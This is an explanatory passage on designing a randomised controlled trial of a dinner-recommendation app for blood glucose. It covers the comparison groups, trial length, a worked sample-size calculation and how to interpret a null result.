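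For Ruth's app, a developer could assign people at random to three groups. The first would get dinner recommendations based on their own forecasts. The second would get the same number of messages from the same app, but every message would repeat one rule, such as replacing half the rice with beans or vegetables. The third would eat as usual. Everyone would wear a sensor and log their meals, so any effect of keeping a diary would be the same in all three groups.

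The trial should randomise people instead of evenings, because what Ruth learns from the advice stays with her. For the same reason, an N-of-1 trial is better suited to comparing two dinners than to testing an app. The main trial should last for months, long enough for people to tire of the messages, and the analysis should keep everyone in their assigned group, even those who ignored the advice. Besides glucose, the researchers should record episodes of low glucose, enjoyment, time and cost. Participants could state before the trial how much each of these matters to them.

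A trial like this has to be large. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference at the usual 5% significance level,

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² ÷ difference²

Suppose that people's average peaks over the trial have a standard deviation of 15 mg/dL, and that the app lowers them by 6 mg/dL compared with usual habit. Detecting that difference takes about 98 people per group. If the simple rule achieves half of the improvement, the app beats the rule by 3 mg/dL, and detecting that takes about 392 people per group. A company that compares its app only with usual habit therefore needs a quarter as many people per group, and its app looks better.

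If the app does no better than the rule, the developer may be able to see why from its log of recommendations and choices. If people followed the recommendations and their glucose was no better, the forecasts probably failed to identify the better dinner. If they mostly cooked something else, better forecasts would change little, and the developer should find out what people disliked about the advice.
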